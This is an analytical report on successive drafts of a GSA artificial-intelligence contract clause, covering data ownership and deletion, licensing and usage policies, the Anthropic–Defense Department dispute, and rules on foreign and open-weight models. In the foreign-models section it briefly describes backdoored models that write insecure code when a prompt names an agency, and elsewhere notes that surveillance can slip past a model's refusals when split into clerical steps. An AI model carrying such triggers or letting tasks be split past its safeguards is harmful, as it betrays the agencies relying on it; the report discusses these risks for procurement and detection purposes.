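Contractors had good reason to worry about the March draft, which listed system prompts among the Data Inputs that the government would own. Burr & Forman, in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, read the draft as also claiming fine-tuned models, search indexes and prompt libraries. Baker Botts warned in *GSA's New AI Clause* that improvements, feedback and derivative works tied to government data would become government property as soon as they were created, regardless of who paid for them. The firm noted that no standard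 federal or defense procurement clause claims a vendor's feedback.

GSA softened its terms in June. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, welcomed letting companies keep their earlier training data and model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. PSC also welcomed the protection for contractors' intellectual property but still wanted GSA to narrow the ownership terms. BSA, however, told GSA that its allocation of data ownership "significantly impedes" contractors' rights. Speakers at the July session said that integrators, the companies that adapt models for particular customers, might be unable to reuse their own tools on the next job if those tools counted as custom developments.

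IPWatchdog's article somewhat overstates the threat. The June draft already excluded contractors' background intellectual property from Government Data, as Crowell & Moring noted, and owning a copy of a log does not mean owning the method it records. But the article's concern about disclosure is valid, because a competitor that reads the log can learn the method no matter who owns it.

The September exceptions deal well with material that a supplier brings to the contract. An existing prompt library is Background Data, and the supplier doesn't lose it when the LLM uses it to produce an answer. Logs are still a problem because one entry can mix material from both sides. Suppose an entry contains the supplier's instructions, an analyst's draft solicitation and the model's working notes on how the instructions apply to the draft. The instructions belong to the supplier and the draft belongs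 to the government. The LLM generated the notes while performing the contract, so they look like a Data Output, even if a competitor could reconstruct the instructions from them. The supplier might call the notes "technical system-level generated information", but they reveal something about the agency's work.

The exceptions also give a vendor less protection for improvements it makes during the contract. If the chatbot keeps misreading the agency's solicitations and the vendor rewrites its standard prompt to fix the problem, the new prompt doesn't predate the contract and is hard to describe as independent of it, so the government could claim it as a custom development. To reduce that risk, the vendor could keep dated copies of its prompts and have a separate team, without access to the agency's files, develop its general improvements.

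### Permitted and forbidden uses

The June draft allowed a supplier to use Government Data to perform the contract, to support the product and for any other purpose the contracting officer authorized in writing. It prohibited everything else and specifically barred suppliers from training or fine-tuning models on the data, using it to inform business decisions or giving it to third parties. Letson and colleagues also list advertising, sales and strategy among the forbidden uses. Wiley's June alert, *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, adds a ban on storing the data with a company that the contract doesn't authorize or that hasn't accepted the required flowdown terms.

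The training ban almost certainly remains in force, because OMB told agencies in M-25-22 to restrict such training and Will reports no change to the ban in September. But it can't cover every kind of training. If an agency hires a supplier to fine-tune a model on the agency's past solicitations, the training is the work the agency is paying for. The September text requires suppliers to delete fine-tuned weights when the contract ends, so GSA evidently expected some fine-tuning to be legitimate. The ban is best read as barring suppliers from using the data to improve models they offer to other customers. An LLM can sometimes reproduce passages from its training text, so a supplier that trained its general model on the analyst's draft might expose it to a bidder.

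GSA relaxed the rules on who may see the data. The June draft called for automated processing that restricted human access, and commenters asked for carefully drawn exceptions so staff could examine encrypted data when something broke. The September text lets companies that provide cloud hosting, technical support, security, maintenance and similar services see the data, but "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract.

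Under that limit, a support engineer could probably open the analyst's conversation to find out why the chatbot cut off an answer. Reading the office's entire history would be harder to justify, and mentioning the satellite purchase to the sales team would be a clear violation. The limit is harder to apply to security work, because a company looking for attacks may need to scan all the traffic. Since "necessary" can't do much to reduce what the company sees in that case, it has to apply to how the company uses the data.

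It is also unclear when learning from the work becomes a forbidden use. Tillipman imagines an agency that pays its vendor to study where employees abandon a workflow and to improve it. The vendor can't use the records, or its written findings about them, to improve its commercial model. But its designers may also learn a general principle, such as asking users for fewer details at the start, which their experience with other customers may also support. The June draft did not settle whether they could apply that principle elsewhere, and the new definition of Government Usage Context doesn't either, because it concerns records and not what people remember.

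Tillipman suggests borrowing from the rules on organizational conflicts of interest, which address companies whose contract work gives them an unfair advantage in later competitions. If the same people or systems handled both an agency's data and general product development, the government could infer that the vendor had misused the data. The vendor could rebut that inference with dated product plans or proof that separate teams did the work. This would be fairer than trying to control what designers remember, but it might be expensive for small companies, which may have only one team.

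### Storage, export and deletion

Under the June draft, suppliers had to encrypt Government Data in transit and in storage and keep audit logs. They needed written consent to move the data outside agreed premises or cloud services authorized under FedRAMP, the government's security-approval program. Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026) explained that suppliers also had to keep the data separate from other customers' data. These duties largely date from March, when Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) noted terms on separation, location and limited human review.

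Separating government data through access controls on shared servers is much cheaper than running a second copy of the whole system for government customers. Tillipman observed that the June draft required suppliers to separate the agency's data from other customers' data, but not to separate the staff who support the agency from the staff who develop the suppliers' products.

The June draft's export terms addressed vendor lock-in. Suppliers had to let agencies retrieve Government Data in open or standard machine-readable formats, through a documented interface that other software could use. Suppliers could not impose proprietary formats or technical restrictions that materially impaired a move to another service. The agency in the example could then move its prompts and answers to a new chatbot without copying them by hand.

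Custom developments are harder to move to a new supplier. The agency may own the weights from fine-tuning, but they are often useless without the vendor's underlying model, which the vendor keeps as Background Data. The same is true of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent passages of text so that a system can search them by meaning. A new supplier with a different embedding model would have to compute them again from the original documents. The agency should therefore make sure it can export the documents, even if it owns everything the old supplier built from them.

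When the contract ends, the supplier must securely and permanently delete both Government Data and custom developments. Zava quotes the September text as naming "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches". The supplier must also delete copies, backups and derivatives. Deleting only the analyst's uploaded file would not remove the draft solicitation from the system. Its embedding might preserve much of the meaning, the search index might contain whole passages, and a cache (a temporary copy that speeds up repeated requests) might hold the full text.

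Some kinds of government data are easier to delete than others. A supplier can erase fine-tuned weights if it stored them separately. If it broke the training ban and used the agency's data to train a general model, it could not reliably remove the data without retraining the model. Backups often hold many customers' data together, and suppliers may not be able to erase one customer's data without disturbing the rest. A common solution is to encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy that key when the contract ends, though a contracting officer might question whether unreadable data counts as deleted.

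Whether the vendor must delete a usage record depends on the earlier classification. The vendor must delete the log of 140 queries if the log is Government Usage Context, but can keep a token count that reveals nothing about the agency. If the vendor wrongly decided at the start that the log was not Government Usage Context, it would also keep the log after the contract ended, and its deletion record would probably not mention the log.

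The supplier must document the deletion in writing. Zava advises buyers to ask for the format of that record before they sign, and to check that it covers weights, embeddings and caches as well as uploaded files. The supplier will delete the data unless the government directs otherwise in writing, so an agency that wants to keep its chat history or fine-tuned model has to export it, or tell the supplier to preserve it, before closeout.

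## The government's right to use a model and the supplier's own terms

Suppliers usually restrict how customers use their models through a usage policy, a list of things customers agree not to do. Some of these are already illegal. Others are legal, but the company thinks its model does them badly or does not want to be involved in them. A business or agency that dislikes the policy can look for another supplier, but the Defense Department has argued that public officials should decide on lawful uses and that vendors should have no veto.

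GSA's March draft would have written much the same position into contracts across the government. A week before GSA posted it, President Trump had sided with the Defense Department in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic and ordered every agency to stop using the company's products.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's LLM, since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy for defense work was looser than its commercial one. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance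 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract for AI services.

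Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two restrictions. He argued that Claude could not yet do the weapons work reliably and that a mistake could be grave. The company was concerned that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would not protect people enough. Amodei said the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

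The department's main argument, according to the same court's earlier *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, was that the department, and not a private company, must judge which functions its AI tools can safely perform. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. No commander would want an operation to wait for that call. However, the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself.

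The department has a good answer to the point about reliability, because it tests each new Claude model before approving it for use and could judge the results itself. Testing can't resolve the point about surveillance, which is a claim that the law is out of date. That is a question of public policy, and it is fair to ask why a vendor should settle it. But sellers are ordinarily free to refuse to sell something for a particular purpose, and the department had other vendors.

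On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would designate it a "supply chain risk", a status that can exclude a company from defense purchases. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave some agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. GSA promptly removed Anthropic's models from USAi.

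Burr & Forman discussed GSA's March draft in the context of this dispute. The draft's license covered "any lawful Government purpose", nearly the phrase that Anthropic had rejected, and the draft also restricted refusals based on a supplier's own policies. The timing and wording suggest, but don't prove, that GSA had the dispute in mind.

### Two courts and a new GSA agreement

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had punished it without a fair process. The statute in that case concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no sign of one. Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude running on the department's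 systems. The department had also kept negotiating after the designation, and Michael wrote on 4 March that "we are very close here". Lin blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but wrote that the department remained free to choose its AI vendor.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the other designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case, contrasting financial harm to one company with judicial interference in military purchasing during a conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. The majority considered it reasonable for the Pentagon to act after Anthropic refused to allow the two uses, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion described the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting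 down unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority also rejected the free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Her central point was that a company does not become a supply chain risk under the statute by enforcing its restrictions openly and honestly, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

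The judges disagreed about retaliation, but they were also considering partly different risks. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic could or would sabotage its own product. The D.C. Circuit's majority was concerned that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unsettled contract terms might make it unreliable, which could happen even with an entirely honest supplier. A model can refuse halfway through a task without anyone at the company intervening. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in mid-November.

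Neither case was about what GSA may put in a purchase contract. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling strengthens the Defense Department's negotiating position, because a company that insists on its own limits now risks being excluded from other defense work as well as losing the contract being negotiated.

Civilian agencies have meanwhile gone back to buying Claude. On 27 October GSA announced an expanded OneGov agreement with Anthropic, described in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). Agencies get 40% off usage-based prices for Claude models, with no minimum purchase. The previous deal offered Claude for Government at $1 per user. The new agreement shows that GSA will do business with a company that the Defense Department still excludes. It isn't evidence that either side made concessions on restrictions, because Wilkinson reports no change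 to Anthropic's usage policy.

### The license in the three texts

A license sets out what a customer may do with something that the supplier continues to own. GSA changed this part of the clause more than most between March and June:

| Version | Permitted use | Refusals by the model |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | Any lawful government purpose, for the length of the contract | Not allowed if they rest on the supplier's discretionary policies, but the supplier need not retrain the model |
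| June draft | The contract's specific purpose and scope of work, using commercially available features that the work needs | GSA removed the March restriction |
| September text | Unconfirmed, but probably close to the June draft | No reported restriction |

Under GSA's March draft the license was "irrevocable", so a supplier couldn't have withdrawn it if an agency broke the usage policy. The license extended to the government's other contractors, and it let agencies connect the model to their own systems for any lawful purpose. The draft also said that the AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or of another company in the supply chain. GSA didn't define "discretionary", but a discretionary policy most naturally means one that the company chose and that no law requires, which describes much of a typical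 usage policy.

The next sentence of the draft limited that rule by exempting suppliers from retraining a model or altering its weights. A supplier would have had to switch off a filter that blocked requests under its usage policy and delete any hidden instruction to decline them, but it could have kept refusals that the model learned in training. GSA presumably wanted to spare companies the expense of building a separate model for the government. But the exemption would also have given an advantage to companies that trained their restrictions into the model, where an agency would find them harder to see and negotiate over than a written policy.

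The March draft allowed an agency and a supplier to revise the whole paragraph containing the license when they agreed an individual order, so an agency willing to accept a usage limit could have done so. The draft also required suppliers to report changes that weakened safety measures, which suggests that GSA did not oppose such measures in general. However, the supplier would have started each negotiation from a contract that gave the government the full license, and the agency would have had little reason to narrow it.

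The license was one of the features industry criticized most, according to Kramarczyk and Robbins in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Venable (2026), another law firm advising contractors, emphasized the words "any lawful Government purpose" when it explained the draft to clients. GSA withdrew the phrase and the rule on refusals in June. PSC welcomed the narrower license, but BSA still wanted licensing rights to follow standard commercial practice.

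According to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, the June license covered only the specific purpose and scope of work of the contract, and only the commercially available features, background data and functions needed to do that work. The license would not have let an agency that bought a model to answer questions about benefits use it for another lawful task. But an agency could have obtained a broad license by writing a broad scope of work, such as "general analytical support", so suppliers would have needed to read the scope of work in each order closely.

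It is unclear how the limit to commercially available features applies when a supplier's usage policy restricts what customers may do with a feature. Suppose a company sells a tool for matching names across documents and forbids customers to use it for surveillance. The matching feature is commercially available, but not for surveillance. The draft's wording favors the agency because it refers to features. A supplier could reply that the product it sells commercially comes with the restriction, and that GSA was asking only for what other customers get.

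The license wording in the September text is unconfirmed. Will's account of the changes since June mentions neither a new license nor a return of the restriction on refusals. Bringing back "any lawful Government purpose" would have been the largest reversal since June, and it's hard to believe a reporter following the dispute would have left it out. The June license therefore probably survived in some form. A supplier should still check the wording in GSA's memo, because small changes to the words about scope or features could decide whether its usage policy applies.

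### Which of the supplier's terms the clause overrides

A contract for commercial software usually consists of several documents, and an order of precedence determines which one controls if they conflict. GSA's standard order for commercial purchases ranks software license agreements fourth, a position GSA restored in a rule published in the Federal Register (2018). The March draft treated the AI clause as part of the schedule of supplies and services, which ranks first. It also expressly gave the clause priority over the policies and commercial agreements of the contractor and of companies further down the supply chain.

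The September text keeps this approach. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause prevails over conflicting policies, terms of service and other commercial agreements, including click-wrap and browse-wrap. A user accepts a click-wrap agreement by clicking a button, while a browse-wrap agreement purports to bind anyone who uses a website, whether or not they have seen the terms. An agency employee therefore can't waive the clause's protections by clicking "I agree" on a chatbot's login page. GSA's contracts already contained a narrower rule that such a click doesn't commit the government to unlimited future costs, such as a vendor's legal bills.

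The clause overrides only the supplier's terms that conflict with it, which leaves much of an ordinary commercial agreement in force. For example, it overrides a term that lets the supplier train its general models on customers' prompts, because it bans that use of Government Data. It probably doesn't affect a term on how the supplier calculates its monthly bill.

It is harder to tell whether a usage policy conflicts with the clause, because it does so only if the clause gives the government a right to a use that the policy forbids. The March license gave the government a right to use the model for every lawful purpose, so the clause would have overridden any restriction that went beyond the law. If the September license resembles June's, whether there is a conflict depends on the order. The sentence on precedence does not by itself void a supplier's whole usage policy.

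If an agency buys a model through a reseller and the developer hasn't accepted the clause, the developer could cut off the agency's account for breaking the developer's usage policy. The agency would then have a claim against the reseller but no working model.

### A lawful surveillance task

Suppose a federal law-enforcement agency orders an LLM service through the Schedule to build profiles of several hundred thousand US residents from public social media posts and location records it has bought. Assume the task is lawful. The supplier hosts the model itself, and its usage policy prohibits mass surveillance of Americans.

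The March draft would have favored the agency. Its license covered the task, and the clause overrode the supplier's usage policy. The supplier could not have cited the policy to withdraw the license, and would have had to remove any filter that enforced the policy. Unless the agency consented to the restriction in the order, the supplier would have had to drop it or refuse the business.

Under the June license, the outcome would have depended mostly on the wording of the order. An order for help with routine correspondence would not have covered the profiles, so the policy's ban would have stood. If the order had described the profiles as part of the work, the agency could have argued that the license covered them and overrode the ban. The supplier could have answered that it had never offered the model commercially for that purpose. The agency would probably have had the stronger argument,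 because a company that accepts an order for a particular task can't easily claim later that its standard terms forbid it. But the draft had dropped the rule on refusals, so it no longer expressly required the supplier to remove its filter.

The same reasoning probably applies to the September text, but its data terms could make a supplier's usage policy hard to enforce. Suppliers often enforce these policies by having staff read conversations that a filter has flagged. The clause limits such access to what is needed to perform the contract, and checking whether an agency has broken the supplier's policy may not qualify. The supplier might then have a valid restriction but no permitted way to check whether the agency follows it.

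These contract terms do not change how the model itself responds to an agency's request. The order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity as it happens, and has customers agree to a usage policy. A contract clause can cancel the policy and require the supplier to turn off the safeguards. The effects of training stay in the model's weights, which even the March draft did not require the supplier to change.

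The agency could therefore win the contract dispute and still have a model that refuses to build the profiles. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a milder version of this problem in 2025, when the general commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make Claude usable for the CDC's mission. An agency that had just overridden the supplier's policy could not count on that cooperation.

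A supplier's terms can also forbid a use that the model doesn't block. The court found that the usage policy in the defense deployments was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the ban on surveillance. Refusals learned in training might not have stopped the surveillance either. A model that declines to profile a named person may still pull addresses out of one file and match them against another, because each step looks like ordinary clerical work. The model also can't check whether the agency has legal authority for the task, so its refusals won't match what the law forbids. An agency with a sensitive but lawful task should name it in the order and test the model on it before buying.

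## Foreign-controlled models and open models

Much of a model's behavior comes from its training, so an agency has reason to care who trained it. A developer could train a model to do harm only in rare circumstances, for example by writing insecure code when a prompt names a particular agency, and ordinary testing might never reveal the behavior. Other risks come mainly from the supplier. A foreign government could use its law to make a supplier hand over data that a US agency had sent. An agency could also come to depend on a foreign supplier that later cuts off access.

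GSA's first approach was to ban AI systems based on where they were made. In June it switched to a preference based on who controls the supplier, and in September it eased some terms for models that outsiders can inspect in full.

### The March ban

In March, GSA defined American AI Systems as those "developed and produced in the United States" and required contractors and their service providers to use only these systems. The ban also covered foreign-made and foreign-controlled components. Unlike the license, the ban could not be negotiated in individual orders. Lawyers treated it as the most newsworthy part of the clause, for example in Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026).

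The ban would have shut out companies from friendly countries, such as the Canadian LLM developer Cohere, as well as American companies. In comments on the March draft, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) pointed out that companies based in the US often use cloud infrastructure around the world, train on data from abroad, employ developers overseas and build on open-source components written by international communities. Read literally, the draft would have disqualified an American chatbot if a volunteer in the Netherlands had written part of its AI software.

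A ban on foreign systems is a direct way to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. It is less reliable against hidden behavior in a model, because anyone can publish harmful text online that an American developer may then collect as training data. It has little to do with foreign access to data, which depends on who holds the data and where. The March draft covered foreign access separately, in its rules on where suppliers could keep Government Data.

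### The June preference

Under the June draft, contractors were to "maximize the use of" LLMs that met criteria for US jurisdiction and control, Kramarczyk and Robbins explained. According to Letson and colleagues, the criteria were whether the company behind the model was a US entity under US jurisdiction, whether a foreign government could compel it to act, and whether a foreign adversary controlled it. To identify foreign adversaries, GSA relied on a Commerce Department list that includes China and Russia. Contractors could still use incidental foreign components, such as open-source software or published research, if these created no foreign-control risk. PSC welcomed the change to risk-based screening.

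These criteria are much better suited to the risk of foreign access to data, since a company that a foreign government can't compel is less likely to give that government an agency's files. They also reduce the chance of a politically motivated cutoff. They are less useful for predicting how a model behaves, because foreign control of its developer is at most a reason for suspicion.

It's unclear whether "maximize" requires a contractor to pick an American model that costs five times as much as a foreign one, or whether the contractor can weigh the price. It's also unclear whether a contractor that uses several models should count the models, the queries or the money spent on each.

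Both drafts had a disclosure rule that dealt more directly with a model's behavior. The March draft required contractors to report within 30 days of award whether a system had been changed to comply with a regulatory framework outside the US federal government. The June draft required them to certify whether the LLM was configured to comply with non-US statutes or policies. The Coalition objected that developers typically don't share this information with the companies that resell or integrate their models, and asked GSA to protect contractors from liability when a developer refuses to disclose it.

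The Business Software Alliance (2026), or BSA, wanted GSA to drop the disclosure, or to require it only when a foreign government had asked for a material change to the standard commercial product. BSA's narrower requirement would miss restrictions already built into the standard product. For example, Chinese rules on AI services restrict political content, and a Chinese developer may build those restrictions into the model it offers everyone. A contractor using that model would have nothing to disclose.

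### The objections from open-model companies

A rule about foreign models is largely a rule about open-weight models, because Chinese companies make most of the capable ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese labs "the global default" for open-weight AI. Hedlin also cites a July estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. An integrator that wants to run a strong model on its own servers is therefore likely to consider a Chinese one.

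Nvidia warned GSA that the June draft's flowdown terms would shut companies that publish such models out of government contracting. Bruce Andrews wrote, in the comment that Will quoted, that putting the burden on publishers was "the opposite of the safeguarding outcome GSA intends". Palantir objected to liability for outside models that its platform runs but that it doesn't control.

Nvidia also pointed GSA to a July letter that it had signed with more than 230 companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that open weights let organizations control their own data, adapt models to their needs and avoid being tied to one provider. Microsoft (2026) posted the same letter, which compares open models to the open-source software that the US military and federal agencies already use. The signatories also concede that open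 weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer can't recall a model after releasing it and modified versions are hard to trace. Because the letter's case rests on American leadership, it supports buying American open models much better than it supports buying Chinese ones.

BSA went further and asked GSA to expressly permit open-weight models of foreign origin if they met the security and data-protection rules already in the FAR and FedRAMP. It argued that contractors often cannot tell where a model came from. A developer may fine-tune somebody else's model or use its answers to train a smaller one (distillation). The new weights still reflect the original model, but the documentation may not mention that model. BSA called this "hidden lineage" and complained that the June draft included no test for whether a model derives from a foreign one and did not specify how far back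 a contractor had to look.

BSA also wanted GSA to delete "incidental", because a foreign model at the center of a product might not qualify as an incidental component. It asked for an exemption for research in isolated environments, since companies routinely compare their products with foreign models and might otherwise have to stop or leave the Schedule.

BSA overstated the draft's effect when it said that a US company's system would become ineligible if the company had used an open-weight model early in development. Under the draft, contractors were to maximize their use of qualifying models, but other models were not banned outright, and some foreign components were allowed. The argument about lineage is sound, though, because a contractor that doesn't know a component is present can hardly certify that the component creates no foreign-control risk.

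### The September text and its three kinds of openness

The final clause still contains requirements on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control, since GSA wrote an exception to them. The exact duty is unconfirmed, but the clause probably still requires contractors to "maximize" their use of American LLMs, because OMB's policy uses that word and Will's account of the changes doesn't mention a new ban or a decision to drop the preference. Contractors should check the wording in GSA's memo before they offer a foreign model, because they could offer one under a preference but not under a ban.

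The exception depends on three new definitions, which *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* sets out:

| Category | What the public can get | Must foreign-control terms go into subcontracts? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully Open Model | The architecture and parameters, the code for training, validation, inference and data processing, and the datasets for training, validation and testing | No |
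| Open-Weight Model | The parameters, but not the corresponding training code and data | Yes |
| Open-LLM Component | Source code for part of an LLM system, under a license that lets anyone use, study, modify and redistribute it | No |

Few well-known models are fully open. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, are among the closest. Most developers keep their training data private, partly because it may contain copyrighted or personal material and partly because competitors could learn from it. A model with public weights and training code but private data falls between the definitions, but it clearly isn't fully open, so it gets no exception.

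An Open-LLM Component would be something like the program that loads a model's weights and runs them. GSA tied the term's definition to the treatment of open-source software in NIST SP 800-53, the federal catalogue of security controls. A supplier would have a weak argument for counting the weights themselves as a component, even though many developers release them under an open-source license. Weights are long lists of numbers, not source code, and GSA would have had no reason to define open-weight models separately if weights already qualified.

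The exception covers only flowdown. According to Wiley, a prime contractor doesn't have to pass the foreign-control terms to its subcontractors for a fully open model, but nothing in Wiley's description releases the prime contractor from its own duties. The exception also does little for the publishers Nvidia was worried about, since those that never handle Government Data aren't subject to flowdown anyway. It will mainly affect companies between the publisher and the prime contractor, such as an American cloud company that runs a model for the prime contractor.

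### Whether inspection is the right test

The best reason to treat fully open models differently is that outsiders can investigate how they came to behave as they do. Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever a prompt mentions the Navy. A researcher with only the weights can test prompts and study the model's internal activity, but might never try the right phrase. A researcher who also has the training data can search it for examples that pair the Navy with faulty code. The data also helps with the problem of hidden lineage that BSA raised, because a dataset full of another model's answers may show which model wrote them.

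Full openness makes hidden behavior easier to find, but the definition requires only that the material be available for inspection, not that anyone inspect it. Training sets can run to trillions of words, so a small number of harmful examples would be hard to find. A developer could also publish a clean dataset and train on a different one. The surest check would be to retrain the model from the published material and compare the results, but that would cost far more than most integrators could spend on one contract.

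The main argument against the distinction is that an open-weight model on an American server doesn't send anything to its developer. The weights are a file, and when a cloud company in Virginia runs that file, the company's own machines process the prompts and produce the answers. The Chinese lab that made the model doesn't learn that the conversation took place. An AI agent with internet access could in principle send data out, but the host can block its connections. The developer could stop publishing new versions, but it can't switch off the host's copy.

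That argument largely answers the worry about foreign access to data, for open-weight and fully open models alike, but it doesn't address hidden behavior. GSA's exception is poorly matched to its condition, because it lifts terms about jurisdiction and foreign control but requires that code and data be open to inspection, which mainly helps in assessing behavior. To address foreign access to data, it would be better to ask who runs the model and where. Publishing the model's data helps with detecting hidden behavior, but the agency would still need to test the model.

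Limiting an agency to fully open models would also rule out most of the capable models it could host itself. Hosting an open-weight model lets an agency keep its data on systems it controls and may cost less. American open-weight models partly solve this problem. They don't get the exception, but the foreign-control terms should be easier to meet with them, unless their developers built them on a Chinese model without saying so.

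White House officials said in August that the federal government would review only closed models for security risks, Will reported, though they did not rule out changing that as the technology advances. An integrator that wants to use an open-weight model therefore has to do its own testing or find someone else's.

Companies have continued to push for broader access. Victoria Espinel (2026), BSA's chief executive, wrote in August that customers expect to choose between open and proprietary models, and that many software services let them bring their own. In December, BSA urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing benefits across industry sectors, including lower AI costs (Dille, 2026). Lower costs are a good reason for an agency to want these models, but they don't address the concern about how a model might behave.

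### One integrator and two models

Suppose an integrator with a Schedule contract sells an agency an assistant for searching the agency's case files. The integrator pays an American cloud company to run the model on a FedRAMP-authorized government cloud. Because the cloud company runs the model, the integrator must flow the clause down to it.

One version of the product uses Qwen3.8, a Chinese open-weight model. The other uses a hypothetical fully open model from a Chinese university, so the two models differ only in how much their developers have published.

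| | Qwen3.8 | The fully open model |
|---|---|---|
| Data-protection terms in the cloud company's subcontract | Required | Required |
| Foreign-control terms in that subcontract | Required | Not required |
| Records of the integrator's checks on the cloud company | Required | Required |
| Proof that the model meets GSA's definition of fully open | Not relevant | Needed to use the exception |
| The integrator's own duty to favor American LLMs | Applies | Probably applies |

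With Qwen, the integrator has to put the foreign-control terms in the subcontract and get the cloud company to attest that it meets them. The cloud company can honestly attest that it is American, that the model runs on its own servers and that the developer has no access to them, but not that the model came from an American company. Whether that is a violation depends on what "foreign control" refers to. It could refer to the copy in use, which the cloud company controls, or to the developer, in which case a Chinese model fails however securely the cloud company runs it.

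The integrator should also keep a record of which version of the weights it used, where it downloaded them and why no American model was suitable. The reason for not using an American model matters if the duty to "maximize" has survived. If the June certification has also survived, the integrator would have to find out whether the developer had configured the model to follow Chinese law, and might have to say that the developer probably had.

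The fully open model involves less paperwork for the cloud company, but the integrator must be able to show that every item in the definition was public. A link to the developer's website may not be enough. If the developer later removed a dataset after a copyright complaint, the model would no longer be fully open to inspection, and it is unclear whether the exception would lapse mid-contract. Dated copies of the published material would at least show that the model qualified when the integrator chose it. The integrator would probably still need to explain why it didn't use an American LLM.

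Customizing the model could also disqualify it. If the integrator fine-tunes the fully open model on the agency's case files, the new version's training data includes confidential government records, which nobody can publish. On a literal reading, the new version is no longer a Fully Open Model. A sensible contracting officer would probably apply the definition to the original model, but the definition as Wiley reports it doesn't mention modified versions.

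The arrangement with the cloud company matters as much as the choice of model. If the integrator rents plain servers and runs the model itself, the cloud company stores the agency's data but does no AI work, and the clause doesn't flow down to it. There is then no subcontract to which the exception could apply. The integrator still has its own duties on foreign control, and the September changes, as Wiley and Will describe them, don't make those duties lighter for a fully open model than for Qwen.

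## Accuracy, ideological content and the government's own tests

An agency can learn little about how a model will answer a question from knowing who built it, so the clause also covers the answers. Suppliers must work towards accuracy, and the government may run its own tests on the product and stop using it. GSA's drafts also included an executive order's political requirement that LLMs bought by the government be ideologically neutral. In September GSA removed most of that requirement but kept a right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase it has not defined.

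### The executive order of July 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It directs agency heads to buy only LLMs developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological-neutrality principle requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of such a dogma.

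The neutrality principle also forbids developers to deliberately encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them. A model may therefore write a one-sided speech on request. A developer may also instruct its model to take a particular view of a disputed subject, as long as users can see the instruction.

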